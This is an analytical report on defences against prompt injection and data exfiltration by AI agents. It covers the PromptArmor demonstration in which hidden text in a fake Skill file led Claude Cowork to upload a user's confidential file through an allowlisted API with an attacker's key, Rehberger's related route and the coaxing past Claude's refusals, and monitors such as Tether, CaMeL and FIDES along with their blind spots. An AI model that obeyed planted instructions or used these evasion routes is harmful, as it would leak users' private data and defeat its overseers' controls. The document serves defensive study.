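The FIDES policy covers more than sends, so its result probably overstates how much ordinary work would be lost by closing egress alone. The result also reflects the policy as FORGE enforces it, not the whole FIDES system. Still, losing 50 percentage points of ordinary work is a lot for reducing successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.6%, especially when selecting the tools in advance reduced them to 3.1% with a much smaller loss.

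Human approval would let the assistant reply again, but it has the weakness that Anthropic's experiment exposed. Millstone and colleagues argue that an approval must apply only to the exact call the system held, so the agent cannot get approval for one message and send another. The system should also block the call if nobody answers before a deadline. Their released prototype can hold a call but cannot resume it, so their experiments do not show how well approval works.

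A reset gives the assistant a clean session, but it also discards the message the assistant was supposed to answer. One solution is to give each email thread its own session, with access only to that thread, and allow replies only to people who have already received all of it. A hijacked assistant could then send them no private information they did not already have. But the assistant also could not check the user's calendar to answer a simple question about a meeting.

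Schneider and colleagues similarly suggest splitting long workflows into smaller ones. A new segment can start at the level of the data it inherits, but DSCC starts it at Public if that level is unknown. A missing label could therefore remove the restriction that applied to the previous segment.

Removing private details before they reach the agent, as with the scheduling assistant, may avoid the problem, because P would not need to switch on. Millstone and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on mock versions of two business services. In the main comparison, drawn from 3,621 trials, the share of runs with an exposed secret or a forbidden action fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests the agents completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 points. In four final answers, however, an agent correctly reconstructed a protected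 value that had never entered its context, so a P bit based only on what the tools returned would have stayed off.

Another possibility is to filter private data on its way out. Palumbo and colleagues tried this by splitting the OpenClaw assistant into separate agents for the user's private life, manager, project team and clients. When the manager's agent asked about the user's availability, the private agent's first answer mentioned medical appointments and a failed client pitch. A language model rejected that answer, and a second attempt gave only the days and times. The second attempt was based only on the rejected answer and the reason for rejecting it, so it could not add more private details from the original files. But the filter is a language model, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it might miss a cleverly worded disclosure.

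Narrower labels seem more promising for routine mail. The provenance policy completed almost twice as many ordinary AgentDojo tasks as the FIDES policy, with a similar rate of successful attacks. Under such a policy, an assistant could read strangers' messages and still write to an accountant whom the user had named, but not to an address found only in a stranger's message. Labels on single files or values can be narrower still. However, the provenance policy's completion rate on ordinary tasks was 21 points lower than that of the agent with no additional defence. The test also used one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, so it does not show how well the policy would resist an attacker who had studied its rules.

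## The Claude Cowork demonstration of January 2026: a file that left through an allowed address

A monitor that stops data from leaving has to know which calls can send it out. Many products let the code an agent runs contact only the servers on an allowlist, and block all other traffic. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed an agent sending a user's confidential file to an outsider while contacting only servers on the list.

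The agent was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, which reads, edits and creates files on a user's computer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that it launched as a research preview for subscribers on plans costing $100 or $200 a month. PromptArmor published its demonstration two days after the release.

### How the file left

Anthropic had designed Cowork assuming that the agent would misbehave at some point. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the first version ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. On the user's computer, the agent could reach only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. A proxy checked the destination of outgoing traffic against an allowlist. The list included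 Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork could not work without it.

In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property records, then uploads a Word document of the kind people share on forums. The document is disguised as a Skill, a file of reusable instructions for Claude, but it also contains instructions in text too small and pale to see. The user asks Cowork to analyse the records with the Skill.

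The hidden text contained instructions for the agent to find the largest file it could and upload it through Anthropic's file-storage API, using an attacker's API key included in the text. The key determines which account a request belongs to, so a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers went into the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. Cowork did not ask the user for approval at any point.

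Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine did not stop the attack, because the planted document contained the attacker's own credential.

In the Pac-Man chain, the private text passed through the agent's context, but this upload didn't require that because a single command could open the file and send it. Private data may well have been in the context anyway, since the user had asked for an analysis and Anthropic describes Claude as reading other files in the folder first. But if the agent had gone straight to the upload, a monitor that checked only what tools returned could have missed the private read.

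PromptArmor demonstrated this attack on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, sent customer records out by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious guide for software developers. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model.

### The same route in October 2025

Johann Rehberger had found the route before Cowork existed. In *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes reading the list of hosts that Claude's code-running feature could contact under its default setting, "Package managers only". Package managers are services from which programmers download software components. The first host on the list was Anthropic's API, which is not a package manager.

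In Rehberger's demonstration, a planted document led Claude to save the user's most recent chat to a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. The interface accepted up to 30 MB per file, and an attacker could upload several. The first attempt worked, but Claude then refused for a long time, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually made the request look ordinary enough that Claude followed it again.

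Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. Five days later, it confirmed that leaks of this kind were in scope and attributed the closure to a mistake in its process. The route was still open when Cowork launched in January. Rehberger had argued that the problem was a security flaw in the default network settings, and the eventual fix supports him, since Anthropic changed the proxy rather than the model.

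### What a list of hosts leaves out

A host often serves many customers, so the address `api.anthropic.com` doesn't show whose account a request will use. A proxy that doesn't decrypt web traffic can see little more than the address, because encryption hides both the API key and the requested operation. Cowork's proxy let the file through because its destination was on the list of allowed addresses.

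Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a host allows every function the agent can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Cowork needed access to the API to communicate with Claude, but the same entry permitted file uploads to any Anthropic account.

Defenders of ordinary cloud systems have long faced the same problem. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists it as *Transfer Data to Cloud Account*. An intruder copies data to another account at the victim's own cloud provider, so the transfer can blend into normal traffic. In some recorded incidents, intruders backed up whole cloud machines and moved the backups to separate accounts.

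Allowlists can fail in other ways. Willison describes a PromptArmor attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, whose browser could reach only a default list of hosts. The list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Salesforce's agent product still allowed requests to a web domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought the domain and received customers' contact data in their server's log. Checking which account a request used would not have helped there, because the researchers controlled the host itself.

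GitHub is a harder case because agents have good reasons to contact it. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, written for a different product, Claude Science, notes that the agent's code uses the GitHub hosts to both fetch and push code. An operator who allows GitHub for downloads therefore also allows uploads, unless something checks which operation each request performs.

A list of allowed hosts still stops the simplest thefts. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in an internal exercise, tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. A host list that left out the researcher's server would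 have blocked all of those transfers, but not an upload to the researcher's account on an allowed service.

### Checking the account or the credential

The proxy could have checked more than the host. The table compares three checks on the Cowork upload.

| Check | What the system compares | Result for the Cowork upload | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host | The destination with a list of approved servers | Allows it | Anything that an approved server lets any customer do |
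| Account | The organisation that owns the key with a list of approved organisations | Blocks it, if the attacker's organisation is not on the list | Transfers to other users inside an approved organisation |
| Credential | The key itself with the one issued for this session | Blocks it | Anything harmful that the session's own credential permits |

*Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes an account check that Anthropic sells to businesses. A company's proxy attaches a list of approved organisations to each request for Claude, and Anthropic refuses requests from any other organisation, including those that use an API key. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to attach the list. Anthropic tells administrators to overwrite any list already attached to a request, presumably so that software inside the network cannot supply its own.

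This feature is mainly meant to keep employees from using personal accounts at work. Cloudflare documents an equivalent for Google Workspace, and OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes one for ChatGPT. Anthropic's feature would have stopped PromptArmor's upload on a network that used it. But Anthropic offers it only to Enterprise customers and organisations using its developer console, while the first Cowork users were individual subscribers. It also cannot cover an agent running on Anthropic's servers, because that agent's traffic does not pass through the customer's proxy.

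Rehberger had proposed a similar check for all users, in which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's fix was stricter. It added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy rejects the attacker's key, and it would also reject another key belonging to the user.

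Anthropic placed this check in the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from those of other programs. On the server, the upload looked the same as any customer storing a file with a valid key. Only the virtual machine had the information that the key did not belong there. However, an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with a proxy running inside it.

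Even a request that carries the user's own token could leak data. An agent might use that token to ask Anthropic's server to fetch an outside web address containing the stolen text, and the fetch would deliver the text to the attacker. Anthropic's new proxy also blocks the request headers that would enable such a fetch. Before allowing a shared service, an operator therefore has to consider what the service can do on the agent's behalf, as well as who receives the data directly.

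### Cowork after the repair

Two days after PromptArmor's report, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic published its own account of the leak and the repair in May. It did not name PromptArmor, but Willison (2026) identified the leak as the one he had covered in January.

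According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, new Cowork sessions now run by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox. This removes the danger of an agent tampering with its own proxy. Anthropic says the proxy restricts traffic to approved destinations but does not say whether it also checks the credential. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours, which limits how long a stolen token is useful but would not by itself stop an agent from using an attacker's key.

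Cowork follows the same network setting as Claude's code-running feature. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* still lists the company's API among the approved hosts, along with GitHub and several package services. Listing the API is not a fault if the credential check works, but that check covers only Anthropic's service. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other hosts on the list allowed similar leaks.

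Network access is off by default for Enterprise organisations. For Team plans, Anthropic's guidance lists the default as off in one place and as package managers only in another, so an administrator would need to check the setting to be sure. Anthropic claims that turning network access off eliminates the risk of a leak from the sandbox, but acknowledges that MCP connections can still communicate with the outside. An agent whose code has no network access could therefore still send private data out through a connected email account. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* adds that the setting does not cover web search or the page-fetching tool.

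A change to the setting also takes effect only when a new session starts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. The two-bit rule requires closing egress partway through a session, so an administrator cannot use this setting to implement the rule.

Anthropic still advises users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, such as financial documents, and to watch for suspicious actions. When Cowork launched, Willison objected that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to spot such actions. The user in PromptArmor's demonstration would have had to notice one malicious command, which connected to an Anthropic address, during a task they had requested.

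### Lockdown Mode: closing channels before the session starts

OpenAI offers an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that closes many outward channels in advance, whatever the session later reads. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations' managed accounts, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intends it for a small group of people who face advanced threats, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

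The restrictions in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* remove a good part of what makes ChatGPT an agent:

- Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so results may be missing or out of date.
- Deep research and agent mode, which carry out longer tasks, are unavailable.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, connect to the network.
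- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.

Serving pages from OpenAI's store would defeat an attack like Paul's on Claude's page-fetching tool, because reading a stored page adds nothing to the log of the attacker's site. This protection works even if the data is labelled incorrectly, but users lose live browsing even in sessions that contain nothing private.

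OpenAI says Lockdown Mode's browsing limit keeps live requests inside its controlled network. That kind of limit alone would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, which sent the file from Anthropic's sandbox to Anthropic's API. This doesn't show that ChatGPT has the same hole, because Lockdown Mode also removes several tools that could make such a transfer, but the provider's own service needs checking too.

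OpenAI identifies connected apps as the largest remaining channel. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app writes that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it does not switch off every app, and administrators choose which actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable any actions in untrusted apps, and to enable writes in trusted apps only if they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. By that standard, an administrator should not allow the public pull request used in the Pac-Man attack, even if the company trusts GitHub.

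OpenAI also warns of leaks through unforeseen combinations of features and undiscovered techniques. Planted text in an uploaded file or a stored page can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

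## Tether: labels that follow files through shell commands

Programming agents such as Codex and Claude Code do much of their work through a shell, which runs whatever commands they write. A single command can read a private file, copy it and send it out, so a monitor must determine what each command does before comparing it with the rest of the session. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system, published in November, that runs each command in isolation, observes its effects and keeps a label on each file.

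### Why reading the command is not enough

It is often hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-line script, written by a language model, that is meant to clean up its own folder. If the user runs it from the wrong place, one part of the line fails and the rest deletes every file the user has permission to delete.

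A command can also start a program whose text the monitor never receives. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, point out that an agent can write a script in one call and run it in a later one, and a check on the later call gets only the script's name. They also studied the written instructions for agents in 64 popular software projects and found that 81% of the projects had at least one instruction that depended on the order of events or the flow of data. One example is a rule that data from a project's `.env` file, which often contains passwords, must not reach the network.

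A session-wide taint label avoids the need to understand each file operation, but it blocks uploads of harmless files along with private ones.

### The same upload, allowed and then blocked

Suppose an agent has a public report, `scratch/report.txt`, and a sensitive inventory of servers, `data/servers.csv`. It uploads the report to GitHub, copies the inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The monitor should allow the first upload and block the second, because the same command now sends the inventory.

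The copy command prints nothing, so the inventory never enters the agent's context. A monitor that set its P bit only when a tool returned private data would therefore allow the theft.

Tether gives each file a secrecy level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and marks it as Trusted or Untrusted. All the files in this example are Trusted, so the table shows only their secrecy levels after each command. The example policy allows an upload to GitHub only if both the file and the agent's context are Public. In the last two commands, the agent prepares and uploads a harmless status file.

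| Command | Agent's context | Inventory | Report | Status file | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any command | Public | Sensitive | Public | None yet | |
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Sensitive | Public | None yet | Allow |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Sensitive | Sensitive | None yet | Allow |
| 3. Upload the report | Public | Sensitive | Sensitive | None yet | Block |
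| 4. Copy a public template to the status file | Public | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public | Allow |
| 5. Upload the status file | Public | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public | Allow |

The agent could also copy the inventory to a temporary file and then copy that file over the report. Each copy would carry the label, so the same upload rule would still block the third command.

Another approach is to search a log of earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a policy language from Amazon Web Services whose rules can do this. A Dogwood rule can block the third command if the log contains a copy from the inventory to the report. But Sistla and colleagues, who wrote their own Dogwood rules for the comparison, found that every additional copy needs another pattern. If there are *m* ways to copy a file, covering chains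 of up to *k* copies takes

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. With three ways to copy and up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and a fifth copy evades them all. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent had read the inventory, but it would also block the status file.

### How Tether finds out what a command does

Tether handles each command in six steps:

1. It gives the command a disposable file layer. The command can read the computer's real files, but its changes and deletions go into a temporary directory.
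2. A tracing program called strace records the command's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network.
3. A local proxy holds back each outgoing network request.
4. Tether translates the recorded calls into abstract actions. There are eleven of these, including read, write, copy and upload.
5. The monitor checks the actions against the policy. For a network request, it does this while the command is still running, and the proxy then forwards or drops the request.
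6. When the command has finished, Tether either commits its changes to the real files or discards them.

The translation in step 4 depends on which files each process (a running program) has read. Tether keeps a set of these files for each process. When one process sends its output to another, Tether passes the set on too. If a process writes to a file after reading one other file, Tether treats this as a copy. If it has read several, Tether treats the result as a combination of them. If it sends data over the network, Tether records an upload of every file in the set. If it prints something, Tether treats the agent as having read every file in the set, because the output goes into the agent's context.

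A copy made with `cp`, a chain of commands or a Python script therefore produces the same abstract action. This also covers the kind of upload in the Cowork demonstration. But Tether's policies identify destinations by host, so a labelled file could still go to an attacker's account on a service approved for sensitive files.

Holding back network requests matters because nobody can undo them once they are sent. If a command sends a permitted request and then tries to edit a protected file, Tether can discard the edit, but the request has already gone out.

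The disposable layer builds on `try`, Lamprou and colleagues' tool for inspecting a command's effects before accepting them. They designed it to catch accidents and say it does not cover malicious programs that know about `try` and attempt to evade it. Tether uses the same technique against attackers, so it needs its own evidence that the isolation and tracing withstand deliberate evasion.

Tracing with strace is also so slow that it delayed the Tether experiments. Faster methods exist. ActPlane tracks labels across processes, files and network connections in the operating system's kernel, and Zheng and colleagues report that this added 1.9% to the running time of agent workloads and up to 8.4% to a large software build. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5% for a kernel monitor that marks processes and files influenced by an agent. These figures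 are not directly comparable with Tether's because both systems do less. ActPlane blocks forbidden actions but does not stage a command's changes for approval, and Agent-Warden only records what happens. Still, the results suggest that much of the tracing overhead is avoidable.

### The state and its update rules

Tether's monitor stores three things, written as *S* = ⟨*T*, *P*, σ⟩:

- *T*, the context taint, combines the labels of everything that has entered the agent's context.
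- *P* is the agent's privilege on the computer, either ordinary user or administrator.
- σ is a map from each resource, such as a file or network address, to its labels. A file has separate labels for its content and for details such as its name and permissions.

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels by taking the more secret level and treating the result as untrusted if either part is untrusted. Writing σ(*r*) for the label on the content of *r*, the main update rules are:

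| Action | Update |
| --- | --- |
| Read *r* into the context | *T*′ = *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) |
| Write from the context to *r* | σ′(*r*) = σ(*r*) ⊔ *T* |
| Copy *s* to *d* | σ′(*d*) = σ(*s*) ⊔ loc(*d*) |
| Upload *s* | No change |

Here loc(*d*) is the label of the destination's location. A write uses the context taint because the model may include something it read earlier in its command. A copy does not use the context taint because the contents go directly from one file to another.

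The example policy allows an upload of *s* if

(*T* ⊔ σ(*s*)).C ⊑ Public,

or if the destination is on an approved list, which here contains only the computer itself. The ".C" selects the secrecy level, and ⊑ means "no higher than". For the first upload, *T* and σ(*s*) are both Public, so the condition holds. For the identical third command, σ(*s*) is Sensitive, so it fails.

A file's label can fall as well as rise. If the agent overwrites the report with the public template, the report's label returns to Public because the report no longer contains any of the inventory. The context taint, *T*, can only rise. If the agent had printed the inventory instead of copying it, *T* would have become Sensitive, and the example policy would have blocked every later upload to GitHub, including that of the status file.

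File labels therefore help most when an agent moves private files around without reading them. If the agent has to summarise a private file, file labels work much like a single label for the whole session. CaMeL and FIDES address this by labelling individual values.

### Results on recorded coding runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks of coding tasks paired with adversarial side tasks. The agent had only its ordinary task in the benign runs and also pursued a harmful one in the adversarial runs. They replayed recordings of these runs to compare Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. They tried auto mode with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

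| Monitor | Attacks blocked, smaller benchmark | Attacks blocked, larger benchmark | Benign runs blocked, smaller benchmark | Benign runs blocked, larger benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

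Tether blocked all 344 attacks, while auto mode missed 29 with its default rules and 37 with the policy. According to Sistla and colleagues, neither version of auto mode detected attacks hidden in scripts, as one would expect from a judge that reads only the command line. But on the larger benchmark, Tether's advantage was small. Auto mode with the policy missed only two attacks there, and Tether blocked about three times as many benign runs.

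Sistla and colleagues consider 57 of Tether's 74 false positives to be correct denials. In 50 of these, the agent edited a protected system file that its task had not mentioned, often while installing software. In the other 7, it contacted an outside host that the task had not declared. The researchers suggest that Tether could ask the user in these cases instead of blocking.

The other 17 came from commands that opened sensitive or secret files without any apparent need for their contents. For example, a text search through every folder opens each file it searches. The system calls don't show whether the agent used what the search read, so Tether treats all of it as used.

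Even a low false-positive rate could produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contained an attack and Tether's combined false-positive rate stayed at 4.7%, it would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack.

Unlike in the read-then-send chain, the agents in this test received the harmful goal directly rather than through a stranger's text. This probably matters little for a monitor that checks only effects. The use of recorded runs matters more, because an agent in a recording cannot try another route after Tether blocks it.

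### How many attacks the 100% covers

The 100% applies only to runs that Tether can replay and model. Sistla and colleagues first removed runs that depended on outside services they could not imitate or that they could not replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, could be captured and had effects that Tether currently models. They do not say how many runs they removed.

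In 28.2% of runs on the smaller benchmark and 22.1% on the larger, a monitor would have to understand the content to judge the agent's actions. For example, an agent might add malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit, which breaks no rule about where data may go. Another 36.3% of runs on the smaller benchmark and 71.5% on the larger involved background processes or databases. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all replayable runs or only of the excluded ones, so they can't be converted into counts.

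Without the missing count, readers cannot calculate what share of the benchmarks' attacks Tether would catch overall. If, for example, 28.2% of the attacks in the smaller benchmark and 22.1% in the larger required an understanding of content, Tether could catch at most about 72% and 78% of them, respectively. The result shows that Tether can enforce a suitable policy on actions it can interpret, but not that it stops every attack by a coding agent.

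Tether can also block all background processes and database access, and Sistla and colleagues count runs that use either as ones it could intercept. They do not report how many legitimate runs this ban would stop. Developers often need an agent to start a server or query a database, so the ban may be much less practical than the policy in the main test.

The policy was also tuned on the benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, which Sistla and colleagues tested on benchmark runs and revised until they no longer blocked too much benign work. They also set each task's labels and permitted hosts from its description, without using information about the side task. This keeps the test against attacks fair, but an operator would have to do the same work for each new project. With less careful preparation, the false-positive rate could easily be higher.

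Tether's developers produced all of these results. They wrote its policy, decided which runs were in scope and ran the comparison with auto mode.

### What the proofs cover

Tether's policies and monitor are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved some general properties of the policy language. For example, a new permissive rule can never override a rule that blocks an action, and a blocked action leaves the stored labels unchanged.

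They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in the tests. One is that Secret data can reach only local hosts, and Sensitive data only those and listed application services. Another is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context starts without any. These results hold for sequences of allowed actions of any length, which testing could not establish.

The part of the second property that concerns the context taint has a short proof:

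1. At the start, the secrecy level of *T* is no higher than Sensitive.
2. Only reading a resource or receiving network data can raise *T*.
3. The policy blocks both actions when the data is Secret.
4. Combining two levels no higher than Sensitive gives a level no higher than Sensitive.
5. So every allowed action leaves *T* at Sensitive or below, however many actions there are.

The full proof must also show that labels follow the data as the agent copies and combines files. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to help write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so this does not make them less reliable. A person still has to decide whether the proved statement expresses what the operator wants.

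The proofs assume that the initial labels are correct. Under the test policy, a file starts as Public and Trusted unless a rule assigns it another label. If a developer keeps a password in `notes.txt` and nobody labels that file, the agent can upload it without violating any of the seven properties.

They also assume that Tether infers the right actions from the system calls. If it misses one way of copying a file, the copy's label will be too low and the monitor may allow an upload that it should block. The proofs for *Agenra* rely on a similar assumption, that each tool has only the effects the application declares for it. That works for a tool with a fixed purpose, but nobody could list the effects of every possible shell command. Tether observes the effects instead, so its guarantees depend on the tracing.

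Sistla and colleagues tested the tracing on generated sequences of file operations for which the correct decisions were known. They carried out the sequences through randomly chosen commands and system calls, then compared the monitor's decisions with the correct ones. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to send out protected files or change protected folders in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third version.

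One of the gaps they repaired involved hard links, which give an existing file a second name. The final zero is encouraging, but another model first checked each command and discarded any that were outside Tether's scope. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attacks through channels that Tether does not model. Tether blocks access to channels that bypass ordinary read and write calls, such as memory shared between programs, instead of tracking them.

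Tether checks one trace at a time, so even with perfect tracing it would miss leaks that only show up when sessions are compared, such as the scheduling assistant's choice of slot.

The proofs assume that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor, its stored labels or the operating system beneath it. The test policy makes tampering harder by denying the agent administrator rights once it has read anything sensitive or untrusted, but the agent can still obtain them before then.

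## CaMeL and FIDES: keeping untrusted content from choosing the next call

Tether's file labels help much less once the agent has read a private or untrusted file. Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. Costa, Köpf and colleagues introduced Microsoft's FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

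CaMeL and FIDES both build on a proposal in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model plans and requests tool calls while a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. They add labels that follow each value. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that CaMeL was an advance after two and a half years of very little progress.

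### One request through both systems

Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the document Bob asked for in his last email". Bob's email asks for a sales report, but below that he has forwarded a message from an outsider, which tells the agent to send the company's salary file to the outsider's address.

An ordinary agent would read the email and then choose its next call from a context that included the outsider's instruction. CaMeL's planning model never receives the email. It writes a program from the user's request alone, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool has run. For this request, the program might be:

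```
bob   = find_contact("Bob")
email = get_last_email(sender=bob)
name  = ask_quarantined("Which document does the sender want?", email)
file  = find_file(name)
send_email(to=bob, body="Here is the document.", attachment=file)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. On the third line, the quarantined model reads the email and may well follow the planted instruction, but it has no tool for sending anything. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains that the injection can only change the value of a variable, in this case `name`.

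The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, it runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that examines the labels on the arguments. If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm, according to TechSpot.

The planner in FIDES chooses one call at a time, like an ordinary agent, instead of writing the whole program in advance, but the software replaces the untrusted parts of each result with variable names. After fetching the email, the planner might receive Bob's address, which a mail server can authenticate, and the name `#email.body#` in place of the text. It can still choose every call in the task without reading that text. It passes the variable to the quarantined model, gets back another variable containing the answer, and passes that one to the file search.

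FIDES marks each value as trusted or untrusted and combines these marks as Tether does. Each value also has a secrecy label, which is the set of people who may read it. When two values are combined, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

The table follows the request through either system, with the labels that FIDES would assign.

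| Call | What the planted text can change | Labels on the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up Bob's address | Nothing | Trusted |
| Fetch his last email | Nothing | Body untrusted; the user and Bob may read it |
| Ask which document he wants | The answer | Untrusted; the user and Bob may read it |
| Find the file | Which file the search returns | Untrusted, because an untrusted name selected it; readers limited to those of both the file and the email |
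| Send it to Bob | The attachment, but not the recipient or the decision to send | None needed |

The outsider's original attack has failed, because no step sends anything to the outsider's address.

### Which file may go to Bob

Separating the two models doesn't stop the attacker from choosing the attachment. If the planted text had instead claimed that the document Bob needs is the salary file, the quarantined model might return that name, and the program would attach the file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a prompt injection makes the quarantined model quote the user's private notes in a reply, which the fixed plan then sends. Labels on the values can stop both leaks, depending on the policy.

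Costa and colleagues describe several policies. The table applies three of them to the final call, assuming the planner has not read the email.

| Policy | A report Bob may already read | A private file Bob really asked for | The salary file named by the planted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every recipient must be allowed to read the data | Allow | Block | Block |
| As above, or the planner chose the call in a trusted context | Allow | Allow | Allow |
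| The call and all its arguments must be trusted | Block | Block | Block |

No policy in the table distinguishes the last two columns. In both, the file's name came from Bob's email and Bob is not one of the file's readers, so the software receives the same labels whether the request is real or planted. It therefore has to treat the two cases alike, as in the two-call proof. The user could tell them apart, and "Send the salary file to Bob?" is at least much easier to answer than whether a whole session looks safe.

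The second policy lets a user deliberately share something private, which a useful assistant has to allow. That makes sense if the user named the file, but less sense if the email did, because the user never decided to share that particular file. Costa and colleagues used a version of this policy for email in their experiments, and it ignores the labels on the arguments when the recipient check fails. Under that version, if a user asked the agent to send a private file "to the address in the email", the attacker could supply the address. Requiring a trusted recipient would close this gap, and they suggest that rule elsewhere in the paper for a messaging tool.

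Under the U-and-P rule, the agent could not have sent even the sales report after reading Bob's email. CaMeL and FIDES can let the agent send it because the email influenced neither the decision to send nor the choice of recipient, and because Bob is allowed to read the attachment. The agent can then answer other people's emails in the same session.

### AgentDojo and the results of 2025

AgentDojo, on which Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE, is the usual benchmark for such systems. Each of its four simulated environments contains both ordinary tasks and attacker goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attack text appears where outsiders' text normally would, such as in the body of an email. Fixed checks then inspect the state of the environment, such as whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome.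 The original *AgentDojo* (2024) had 629 security test cases, and later versions have more than 900.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no defence | 84% | 84% |
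| FIDES without policy checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 61% |
| Ordinary agent with the same policy checks | 42% | 44% |

The second row shows the loss from hiding text in variables, before any policy blocks a call. Most of GPT-4o's loss came from this step, because it often confused the variable names or failed to consult the quarantined model. The stronger model largely solved that problem but lost another 17 points to the policies. Better models will probably not recover those points, because most of the blocked calls are ones the policy is meant to block. Costa and colleagues call the overall loss modest, which seems an understatement for a drop of 23 to 34 points. However, hiding text let FIDES complete more work than an ordinary agent under the same policies, shown in the last row.

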